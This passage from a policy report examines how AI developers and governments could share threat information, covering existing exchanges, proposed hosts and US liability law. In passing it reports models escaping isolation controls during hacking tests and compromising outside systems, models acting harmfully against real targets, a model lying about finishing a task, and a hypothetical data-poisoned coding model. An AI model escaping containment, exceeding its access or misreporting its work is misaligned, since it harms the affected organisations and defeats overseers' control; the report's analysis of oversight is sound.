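The collapse in 2022 happened mostly because one federal partner, which had been sharing about 9 million indicators, stopped. FedScoop reports that the partner had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its system into AIS. The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants.

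The inspector general blamed the loss of participants partly on CISA, which runs the programme and had no adequate strategy for recruiting and keeping them. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the inspector general's review of 2019 and 2020, when participation was still growing, which found that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". Participants who gave feedback for the inspector general's 2025 report found AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 organisations asked had responded, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply.

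AIS costs about $1 million a month. If it cost the same in 2023 and 2024, the cost per indicator fell from about $11 to just over $1, but this does not show that defenders were ten times better off. Anyone judging AIS by volume would have considered 2024 a great success, even though it had about a third as many participants as in 2020.

### What happened when the states' centre lost its funding

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) serves state and local governments, including school districts, hospitals and police departments. The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs it. According to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026), federal money had supported MS-ISAC since 2005 and allowed it to offer free membership. In March 2025, the federal government announced a $10 million cut. The Center for Internet Security temporarily paid for the affected services itself,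 introduced membership fees in June, and lost its last federal support on 30 September.

MS-ISAC had 18,574 members that day. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that it had 5,618 by mid-June 2026, a fall of about 70%. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, taking nearly 500 local bodies with it. Kentucky left after deciding that membership was not worth the price. The fees arrived after many states had passed their budgets, so some members may have left more because of the timing than because they doubted the value of membership.

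The centre has since encouraged states to buy membership for all their local governments at once. Eleven states had agreed by February 2026, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026), and fifteen by June. These agreements cover 2,895 organisations, more than half of the remaining membership. The Center for Internet Security also gives free or discounted membership to 254 of the smallest local governments. It spent roughly $1 million a month subsidising the ISAC in 2025 and won't say how long its support will last. Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill to restore federal funding.

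The centre's data collection fell much less than its membership. It still collects information from about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, and Cybersecurity Dive describes only slight dips. The Center for Internet Security maintains that its intelligence is as good as before because automation has made up for staff cuts, but this claim needs some caution because it sells memberships. The figures suggest that most of the organisations that left had been receiving far more information than they supplied. Their departure barely reduced what the centre can see of attacks, but many of the governments least able to defend themselves no longer receive its warnings.

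### Lantern

Lantern, a programme against online child sexual abuse, is closer to an exchange for information on AI misuse than a bank's threat feed is. The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies, launched it in 2023 after a two-year pilot. A company that finds abuse on its platform can share a "signal" with other participants, such as a web address, an account name or a hash of an image. Recipients must investigate for themselves and may act only if they find a violation of their own rules.

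The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a case in which Meta investigated people who were selling abuse material and arranging to meet children. Meta reported them to the authorities and shared signals through Lantern. The payments company Block used the signals to find 18 connected Cash App accounts. Without the context from Meta, the accounts' transactions would have been difficult to recognise as abuse. Microsoft found several Xbox accounts. Police later made multiple arrests.

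Lantern had 31 companies enrolled at the end of 2025, including three financial institutions. Fifteen had shared signals during the year, up from eight in 2024, and 21 had reported what they did with signals, up from nine. The programme expects members to contribute regularly, which they can do by sharing signals, giving feedback on other companies' signals or reporting outcomes. By that standard, 23 companies were contributing. The rule suits a company that rarely discovers a case first but can tell others whether their signals were useful.

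The results are harder to interpret. Companies shared 983,602 signals in 2025, which led to action against about 31,500 accounts and 27,646 web addresses, in addition to any action the original sender had already taken. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* gives figures of 102,082 accounts and 135,077 addresses for 2024. Action against accounts therefore fell by 69% and against addresses by 80%, even though the number of contributing companies nearly doubled. Action against individual pieces of content rose from 7,048 to 17,778.

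The Tech Coalition treats its totals as a minimum because companies report outcomes voluntarily. It attributes changes between years partly to how companies track results, which may well be right. But it also admits that some signals concern old activity that recipients have already dealt with, and that companies are sharing less account information, which made up under 1% of signals in 2025. The published numbers don't show how much of the change comes from worse signals and how much from worse record-keeping.

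Lantern already covers some misuse of AI. Signals about AI-related abuse material rose from 327 in 2024 to 5,641 in 2025. The most common were links to apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Social media companies supplied all the signals, and the Tech Coalition wants companies that offer AI products to start contributing.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Much of the existing centres' practice would work for AI developers with little change. Staff analysts can check a report and remove the sender's name before anyone else reads it. A default handling label protects a member that forgets to choose one. FS-ISAC's rules forbid members to discuss prices or organise boycotts, and let each member decide what to do with the information. AI developers would need similar rules, particularly when several of them might ban the same reseller. Lantern requires recipients to investigate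 before acting. The same requirement would protect an innocent customer from losing access to every major model because one developer made a mistake.

Anonymity is much harder with few members. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement has six, so the recipient of a report has only five possible senders to consider, and a quoted answer from the model may identify the right one. A host could delay or combine reports on model failures to make the sender less obvious, but it can't do that with an urgent warning about an attacker. Members may have to accept that others will guess who sent those warnings.

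Free-riding is easy to see in a small group. If one of six developers never contributed, the others would soon notice and could raise it at the next meeting. Companies of this size could also easily afford the exchange. A budget of $12 million a year, about what AIS costs, would come to $2 million each. Smaller developers would probably drop out, as the local governments did, unless they were offered a cheaper tier or free critical warnings.

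The financial and telecommunications industries also had advantages that AI lacks. Licensing makes it fairly clear which firms are banks, but an AI exchange has to decide for itself which firms count as frontier developers. The telecommunications industry could convert an existing body into its ISAC, while frontier AI has no long-standing sector body. The planned AI-ISAC would also have to build trust among companies that accuse one another of copying their models.

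The largest difference is probably who suffers the harm. A bank that ignores a warning may lose its own money, and Gordon and colleagues assume in their model that each firm bears its own losses. When someone misuses an AI model for fraud, most of the loss falls on the victims. A developer may therefore value a warning at much less than it is worth to the public, and even strict reciprocity among developers would produce too little sharing. Lantern's members do share, even though children suffer most of the harm. But they face strong public and legal pressure over child abuse, and developers may not face as much over a phishing page.

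An AI exchange would also depend heavily on each member. If one of six developers left, the exchange could lose a large part of its information, as AIS did when the federal partner stopped sharing through it. Cloud companies, security firms and outside researchers could supply some of the missing information, but they cannot see the prompts on that developer's platform.

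## Choosing who runs the exchange and who may join

Six frontier developers already exchange safety and security information under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. Officials, companies and researchers have proposed at least four other hosts, none of which appears to have opened by December 2026.

| Host | Who is in | Who is left out | What government sees | Who pays | Who can hold it to account |
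|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement (since March 2025) | Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | All other developers, security firms, outside researchers | Nothing automatically | The member companies | Its own members |
| AI-ISAC (US government plan) | Undecided | Possibly the developers themselves | Probably regular briefings | Unclear | The Department of Homeland Security, as lead |
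| Shared AI Findings Exchange (draft) | Any organisation that builds or uses AI, in principle | Nobody by rule | Unclear | Unclear | An independent board that no vendor controls |
| AI Threat Fusion Center (one researcher's proposal) | US frontier developers and security agencies | Most people without a security clearance | Whatever companies send, but no user identities or trade secrets | Government and companies together | A joint board, with oversight fixed in law |
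| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (company plan) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Meta and most open-model developers, at first | Unclear | Unclear | The founding companies |

### The developers' own agreement

The Frontier Model Forum had a mandate to set up information sharing when it launched in July 2023, but its members took twenty months to sign an agreement. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with members' experts and lawyers on what to share and which legal protections were needed. The Forum also practised on material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published its threat reports, the Forum helped notify the right researchers at the other companies.

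Members may share three kinds of information. The first is weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. The second is threats, which the Forum defines as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. The third is capabilities that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons, offensive hacking or acting autonomously.

The invented bank fraud probably fits none of these, because the man did not break into a model or trick one, and a phishing page is not a large-scale danger to society. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan political posts would also be hard to place. The Forum deliberately chose a narrow scope, arguing that it brings together the teams who build technical solutions and gives them only what they need. Members can still call each other about a fraudster, but perhaps without the legal protections that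 took a year to arrange.

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with a report. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all restricted to safety and security. A company that receives a jailbreak may test its own models with it, improve its filters, or generate training examples that close a known safety gap. The Traffic Light Protocol doesn't specify what recipients may use information for. The restriction may be hard to maintain for findings about capabilities, because a set of difficult biology questions that tests for danger also measures progress in biology. The Forum's brief describes no way to check how members use what they receive.

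All the evidence on results comes from the Frontier Model Forum itself. In its February 2026 update, the Forum reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also said it had used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance for dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May it added that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It has not published the number of reports, delivery times or an example of an attack that a warning stopped, and it has not revealed whether all six members contribute. Outsiders therefore can't ask whether the information shared under the agreement is getting worse, as Lantern's published totals at least let them do for its signals.

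The Forum announced in February that it would try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership, and it was still working on this in May. It also wants to explore sharing with governments, which now see only what a member chooses to tell them separately. This limit makes it easier for members to be frank.

### The AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the job of creating an AI-ISAC to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry.

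The plan's wording may leave out AI companies, which have the most to contribute. It calls for sharing threat information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", such as banking, health care and power, but the US government does not count AI as one of them. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that urges the government to add AI to the list, with CISA as the lead agency. The change would give AI companies access to a range of federal services and tools.

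In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) want the centre to connect frontier developers with national security agencies, so that each can warn the other. Their report opens with a hypothetical attack in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of an American coding model so that it plants subtle flaws in software written for American users. The developer discovers this nine months after the flawed code begins to spread. An intelligence agency might hear of such a plan well before the developer noticed a problem, but the warning would be useless unless the agency had a contact at the company.

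Officials may intend to include developers regardless of the plan's wording. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the centre would probably help AI companies exchange information and brief the government, which could then alert infrastructure operators. But officials had not settled the design in February 2026, when Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that agencies were circulating a draft memo and that he knew of no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he wanted to balance government and industry leadership and avoid duplicating what companies already had. He also hoped to get the centre right so that the industry would not later create "a separate, parallel group", but companies had proposed two such groups by the end of September.

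IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, doubts that a new one is necessary. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has built an ISAC for phishing or custom malware. IT-ISAC already has forums for AI threats, and the ISACs share information with one another through a national council. The government can already send them any intelligence it has about AI-driven attacks.

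IT-ISAC has an interest in this argument, since a new centre could compete with it for members and attention. The argument is still a good one for attacks on ordinary companies. The regional bank in the invented case needs to hear about the fake login page from FS-ISAC, and whether a model wrote the page matters little to the bank. The argument is weaker for jailbreaks and model failures. Banks can do little about a jailbreak, and the developers that can fix it have no ISAC of their own.

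A private body has also taken the name AI-ISAC. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced a centre in Florida under an association of information-sharing organisations. The announcement promised round-the-clock intelligence tools and a free webinar, but named no frontier developer as a member. If the government opens its own AI-ISAC, it will need to tell companies which of the two should receive their confidential reports.

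### The White House task force and CISA

The US government has moved faster on flaws in ordinary software. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse opened as Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It coordinates the search for flaws so that several companies don't scan the same program, then checks the findings and helps distribute repairs. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* reports that it had already begun collecting flaws when it was announced.

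Developers take part in Gold Eagle because their models can find flaws in other people's software. Its mandate doesn't cover people who misuse a model, or a model that misbehaves. But Gold Eagle shows that the government can open an exchange within weeks when the task is narrow and one department is clearly in charge.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. In *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, Geller (2026) found no sign that CISA was involved. The agency was still missing from public discussion of the task force in November. Experts quoted in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) warned that without CISA, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

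The task force soon took up work that depends on those operators. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying a Reuters story, describes a 12 November discussion of how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. A task force without CISA would have to rely on the agency's existing ties to these industries or build its own.

There is a case for giving the work to an organization other than CISA, which let participation in Automated Indicator Sharing collapse and in February was still trying to replace staff it had lost. But moving the work would not by itself create the missing expertise. CISA also has a formal role in Gold Eagle, so an energy company might report a software flaw to a body that includes CISA and an attack using that flaw to one that doesn't.

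The task force is a coordinator and has no obvious need to hold threat information itself. It could be most useful by deciding which agency receives which information and publishing its decisions.

### A centre for classified intelligence

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than twenty experts and leaders to rank work in AI security. Sharing threat intelligence came second in importance, behind a national deterrence strategy, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The group was small, and some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services. The paper's proposals include having governments share classified threat intelligence with developers, but no existing exchange for developers can handle classified material.

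Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, has the most detailed plan for choosing who runs the exchange and who may join. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) starts with a dispute in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to take down two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic objected that the cause was a single narrow jailbreak, and it restored access eighteen days later after an agreement with the government. Hersman argues that both sides improvised rules because they had no shared set of facts.

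Her AI Threat Fusion Center would bring company and government staff together in secure buildings with classified computers. In the case of the forty accounts asking similar questions about a virus, the developer would send the centre the prompts, the answers and the pattern it had noticed, without identifiable user logs. Analysts with security clearances would compare these with secret intelligence about foreign weapons programmes. If they found a match, most of the developer's staff could not see the evidence and would receive a less secret version, which might only tell them which kinds of request to treat as urgent.

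The centre would also test models against classified threats and judge whether releasing certain scientific data would be dangerous. Hersman would begin with biology because companies already have ways to share information about hacking, while biological misuse is rare and much of what governments know about it is secret. Government and companies would share the costs and lend staff, and companies might receive protection from liability in return.

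Requiring security clearances would limit who could take part in the centre. Clearances are slow to obtain, and Hersman expects them to go only to US citizens, although frontier developers employ many foreigners and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A developer's best expert on a jailbreak might therefore be unable to attend the meeting about it.

Trust may be harder to establish. A developer would be giving evidence of its model's weaknesses to the same government that had just taken two models offline over a jailbreak. Hersman proposes firewalls to keep shared data from being used for punishment or law enforcement, a board with company and government members, and legal oversight modelled on the US National Counterterrorism Center. These would help, but after the June shutdowns a developer might reasonably wait to see them work before sharing anything embarrassing.

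*After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), instead proposes making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the central point for AI risk information, working with CAISI. This hub would mainly connect government agencies. It would need less new administrative structure, but developers would still have to arrange their own access.

### Sharing with the whole industry

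The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, would be much larger. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the plan, which the Open Secure AI Alliance published on 4 August 2026. The chipmaker Nvidia leads the alliance, which has more than 120 organisations, and has asked the wider community to help write the rules.

Under the draft, an organisation would report an incident or near miss confidentially, and anyone affected would receive a prompt warning. Reviewers would then examine the model and its tools, safeguards, monitoring, human operators and suppliers. SAFE could publish the lessons as tests, detection rules and recommended settings for other organisations to use directly.

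This design suits model failures, which the Forum's agreement covers only in part. The Forum's examples of weaknesses all involve an adversary, and it treats a model's autonomy as a capability of concern. SAFE is aimed largely at AI agents, models that act on a computer with little supervision. Muncaster notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both attacked real targets during recent testing. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that when an agent uses access it should not have had, there may be no patch to issue and no signature to search for. Other companies can still learn from the circumstances of such a failure.

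SAFE's size makes it a poor place to share a working jailbreak. If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking a report, a report from one Forum member to the other five would have about a 5% chance of leaking, while a report to 119 organisations would have about a 70% chance. But a large membership also makes it easier to hide who sent a report, which could encourage companies to disclose their own failures.

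Control over the findings will matter because Nvidia, which leads the alliance, has its own products to defend. It sells chips to much of the AI industry and offers open models. The draft promises independent governance in which no single vendor can control the findings. To keep that promise, the exchange would need the power to publish findings even when they embarrass Nvidia.

### The planned standards body

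OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

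Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body modeled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists three tasks for the body: setting standards for testing models before release, setting standards for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. FINRA can fine and expel brokers, but the companies have not explained what would happen to an AI developer that broke the rules. The new body would also have no equivalent of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that supervises FINRA.

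Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted a joint public and private regulator. A Chinese-language account by 李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays The Information's reporting that the White House had drafted an order to create one. The effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The account also quotes someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and thinks companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new body without solving the problem. The same doubt could apply to several of the other hosts.

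The standards body could improve sharing without receiving any threat information. If every developer defined incidents the same way and recorded the same details, their reports would be easier to compare. But members would be as wary of asking early questions there as in a forum that includes a regulator, because auditors certified by the body would be judging them.

### Open-weight, Chinese and small developers

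An exchange should admit companies that can act on a warning and keep it secret, regardless of their size or fame. The host also needs to publish its admission criteria and let someone other than the existing members decide who joins, since members have an obvious reason to refuse a competitor.

Small developers may have nobody available to read a detailed report outside working hours, so free urgent warnings would suit them better than access to a library of jailbreaks. Many small companies build on a larger developer's model, and the larger developer can fix a flaw in that model for all of them.

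Open-weight developers publish their models for anyone to download. They cannot ban a person who runs a copy at home or withdraw a version after someone finds a flaw, so some warnings are useless to them. But they can fix the next version and alert the cloud companies that host the current one. Requiring every member to supply account details would unfairly exclude these developers, because they see few of their users. They could instead test incoming jailbreaks and report which ones worked. Those results would stay sensitive for longer, because a jailbreak that works on a downloaded model will keep working on every existing copy.

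The hosts differ in how they treat developers of open models. Meta, which offers open models, already belongs to the Forum. SAFE would apply the same process to open and proprietary systems. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle includes developers of open models, though the official who announced this did not name them. The standards body expects to leave most developers of open models out of its first evaluations and add them if their models reach a certain level of capability. Some people in the industry fear that the companies included from the start would then write rules that keep competitors out.

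Chinese developers are the hardest to decide whether to admit, because Anthropic accuses several of them of copying its models. A full member would learn how its competitors detect copying, so American developers would probably share less if those companies joined. Export controls are another obstacle. Hersman warns that a company could face civil or criminal penalties for passing on some findings related to weapons.

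Excluding Chinese developers completely also has a drawback, because a fraudster or would-be bioweapons maker who loses access to every American model can still try a Chinese one. A narrow channel could carry warnings of serious and immediate danger without revealing how the sender found out. The sender might give an account name and explain that its owner has been seeking help with a pathogen, leaving out the scientific details. Even a recipient that isn't trustworthy in general could have its own reasons for closing that account. Chinese developers could use the same channel to send warnings back.

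### Links to other governments

Several governments have institutes that test frontier models, and these can contribute information as well as receive it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had engaged in sustained, potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. An exchange about model failures that excluded the institute would lack one of the few sources independent of the developers.

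Hersman considered a joint international centre and rejected it as too complex and slow to negotiate. She prefers to link national centres, starting with the existing relationship between CAISI and the British institute. The other Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada and New Zealand), which already share intelligence with the United States and the United Kingdom, could join later if they can manage the export controls. An international network of AI safety institutes could bring in others.

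In such a network, an American developer would send a warning to CAISI, which would remove what it could not share and pass the rest to the British institute. Each step adds delay and removes detail. This may be acceptable for findings about model capabilities, which change slowly, but it would be no help with an attacker who is already moving from one provider to the next. For urgent cases, a developer would do better to have its own contact at the British institute and permission to call that person directly.

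### Which host suits which information

Working jailbreaks should be shared only within a small group of companies that can test and repair their models, so the Forum is the best available host for them. Its members could also share signs of distillation there, if they agree that opening fraudulent accounts counts as unauthorised access. Lessons from model failures should be shared much more widely, because thousands of companies use AI agents and may make the same mistakes. SAFE is a good place to share those lessons once the developer has repaired whatever an attacker could exploit.

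Findings about dangerous capabilities need to go to the government, since intelligence agencies may know whether anyone is trying to use those capabilities. The June executive order also calls for a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before other trusted partners receive them. The framework covers models with advanced hacking abilities, which leaves a gap in biology that Hersman's centre could fill. Flaws that AI finds in ordinary software should go to Gold Eagle.

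Companies under attack need threat indicators and information about attacker techniques, which the existing ISACs already share within their own industries. But these ISACs lack a supply of information from AI developers. An AI-ISAC would answer IT-ISAC's objection about duplication if it only took warnings from developers and passed them to the centres for banks, hospitals and power companies.

No host fits the hypothetical bank fraud well. FS-ISAC does not admit the developers, and the Forum's categories don't clearly cover an ordinary criminal who moves between models. The Forum could add serious crime to its categories and appoint someone to pass bank cases to FS-ISAC, which would be quicker than waiting for a new institution to open.

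## Protecting participants from legal risk

In the hypothetical bank fraud, an analyst at the first developer has written her warning to the second, and a company lawyer reads it before she sends it. He agrees that the second developer should know, but he worries about who else might read the warning later and how they could use it.

If the developer's warning accuses the wrong man and he loses his accounts with both companies, he may sue. If the accusation is right, the victims may use the warning as evidence that the developer knew about the planned theft and never told the bank. Shareholders could make a similar argument if executives had assured investors that misuse was under control. Because the recipient is a competitor, the lawyer must also consider antitrust law, which forbids companies from working together to restrict competition.

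The warning also contains personal data. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law, limits when companies that carry or store the public's messages may disclose their contents. Companies may disclose them to the government in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but have fewer grounds for sharing them with another company. It is unclear how far the law applies to chatbot conversations. If the man is in Portugal, European privacy law probably applies too, and the developer would need a legal ground for sharing the data, such as a legitimate interest in security.

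A company also risks losing legal privilege, the rule that keeps a client's confidential discussions with a lawyer out of court. Showing a privileged document to an outsider usually ends the privilege over it. If the analyst's warning includes the company lawyer's opinion on who was at fault, a victim's lawyer may later be able to demand that opinion. The simplest precaution is to send the facts without the legal analysis.

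When a company reports to the government, it takes on two more risks. A journalist or competitor can request the report under the Freedom of Information Act, which opens federal records to the public with some exceptions. A regulator might also use the report to start an investigation of the company.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The main US law dealing with these risks is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which did not create the agency also called CISA. Its central rule, in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure with any other company or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, regardless of other US laws. Foreign privacy laws still apply.

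The Act's definition of an indicator covers more than the technical traces that security teams usually mean by the word. Under the U.S. Code, it includes information needed to describe a security flaw, a method of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused, but each must relate to the security of an information system. A "cybersecurity threat" is an action that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. An action that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use is not a cybersecurity threat.

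Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat, if it knows at the time that the information identifies someone. Staff or software can do this. In the bank case, the sender could keep the suspect's email address but would have to remove the name of an unrelated customer in the same records. Recipients must obey any lawful restrictions the sender places on the information, which may give a Traffic Light Protocol label some of the legal force it otherwise lacks.

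Under the U.S. Code, courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a company for sharing or receiving an indicator in line with the Act. Exchanging indicators also does not break antitrust law. The Act creates no duty to share indicators or act on warnings, so the second developer would not become liable under it for reading the warning too late.

The U.S. Code gives further protections to companies that share indicators with the federal government. Sharing an indicator does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection, and the government must withhold the indicator from public-records requests. Federal and state regulators may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement, although it may inform new cybersecurity rules. The word "lawful" leaves room for dispute, because a regulator opening a case usually believes the company broke the law.

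The protection from lawsuits also depends on the channel. Electronic reports to the government generally have to go through a process run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), with exceptions for follow-up messages and for a regulated company writing to its own federal regulator. An email to CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, would probably fall outside that process. The president can designate a second agency to receive reports, but not the Defense Department or the NSA. Companies sharing with each other don't have to use the DHS process, but the Act's provision that sharing does not waive privilege covers only what they give the federal government.

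### Four AI examples

The Act predates today's frontier models. The table shows how the Act's wording applies to four kinds of warning a developer might want to send, though a court could interpret that wording differently for some of them.

| Warning | Does the Act apply? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal is using a stolen API key | Clearly | He has unauthorised access to a system |
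| A jailbreak works on a model | Clearly if it exposes data or credentials, doubtful if it only produces forbidden advice | Whether the safeguard counts as a security control |
| A user is seeking help with a weapon | Probably not | He isn't threatening an information system |
| A model acted against its instructions | Probably if it broke into a system, doubtful in most other cases | Whether the model's action threatened a system |

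The theft of the key is an ordinary security incident. A developer could tell others how the thief got the key, which addresses he used and what he did with it.

A jailbreak may not count as a method of defeating a security control under the Act, which defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to grow a pathogen protects people outside the system. A developer could argue that a jailbreak harms the model's integrity by making it do what its owner forbade. An opponent would say that the model is working as built and the user has only broken the terms of service. The developer has a better argument when the jailbreak produces malware, because someone will probably use the malware against a computer.

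The Act lets the government use cyber threat indicators to prevent attacks with weapons of mass destruction, but a company can share information under the Act only if that information qualifies as such an indicator. A warning about someone seeking a nerve agent could qualify if that person is also a hacker, but probably would not otherwise. In the earlier example of forty accounts asking about a virus, the analyst could not safely rely on the Act to ask other developers whether they had seen the same thing.

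Some of the most serious model failures may meet the Act's definition. According to OpenAI's account, relayed by EconoTimes, its models bypassed isolation controls during internal hacking tests in July 2026. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Act's definition refers to an "action" and doesn't require a human attacker, so the Act would probably protect OpenAI if it shared how the models got out. But a model that lies to a user about finishing a task doesn't threaten anyone's system, so the Act wouldn't protect a developer that shared that finding.

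Contracts can fill part of the gap. Members of an exchange can promise not to sue one another and to keep reports confidential, but those promises do not bind customers, shareholders or regulators. Congress could do more by adding three kinds of information to the definition: methods of defeating AI safeguards, evidence that someone wants help with a mass-casualty weapon, and dangerous model behaviour. Each would need its own privacy rule, because a chatbot conversation can reveal far more about a person than a network address does.

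### Lapses and short renewals

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and has since renewed it for months at a time.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expired |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress renewed it until 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | It expired again for several days |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signed a renewal until 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | A new law moved the expiry date to 11 December |
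| 8 December 2026 | The House introduced a stopgap bill that would extend it again |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) records the first two lapses, and *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the September extension. The December bill would fund the government until 19 March. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the Act would expire at the end of that week unless Congress acted.

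Information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected under the Act's *Effective period* section in the U.S. Code, but information they share during a lapse is at risk. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, warned after the first expiry that companies had lost the liability and antitrust protections, the exemption from public-records requests and the limits on regulators, and that sharing might fall as a result. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the February renewal applied retroactively from the first lapse. But a lawyer deciding in October 2025 whether to approve a warning could not have known that it would.

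About three dozen business groups, including banks and utilities, asked Congress in November 2026 to renew the cyber threat-sharing law for another ten years, keeping its protections in place through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). They cite AI threats as a reason to hurry (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Their best argument is that companies need time to negotiate agreements, connect software and train staff, and are unlikely to do so under a law that may expire in ten weeks. The Trump administration has also repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal.

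The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on speech. Paul has accused the agency CISA of pressing social media companies to remove lawful posts. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) observed that the agency's role has become central to the debate, even though its legal basis is separate from the information-sharing law. Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take control in January, and Matishak expects Maggie Hassan to replace him.

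Privacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the original bill, as did Senator Ron Wyden. They feared that it would be used for surveillance, and the text partly supports this concern. A company has to remove unrelated personal data only if it knows the data is there. Agencies automatically share with one another whatever arrives through the government's real-time channel, and can use it to investigate fraud, identity theft, espionage and trade secret offences. These objections carry more weight for AI because a developer may have little evidence to share besides users' private conversations, whereas a security team can describe most network attacks without including any.

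According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, a longer extension gives companies certainty, while a shorter one gives Congress time to see how the Act works alongside newer laws. Congress could get much of both benefits by renewing the existing protections for ten years and requiring a review of the definitions after two. Renewing the current wording alone for ten years would help banks and utilities, but would leave it unclear until 2035 whether the Act protects most warnings about model failures.

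### What the White House can offer

The administration has been looking for protections that don't depend on Congress. On 12 November, the White House AI task force discussed letting operators of critical infrastructure disclose flaws and attacks "without fear of legal consequences", according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). A vice chair also reported progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The task force did not adopt any rules or create any legal protections.

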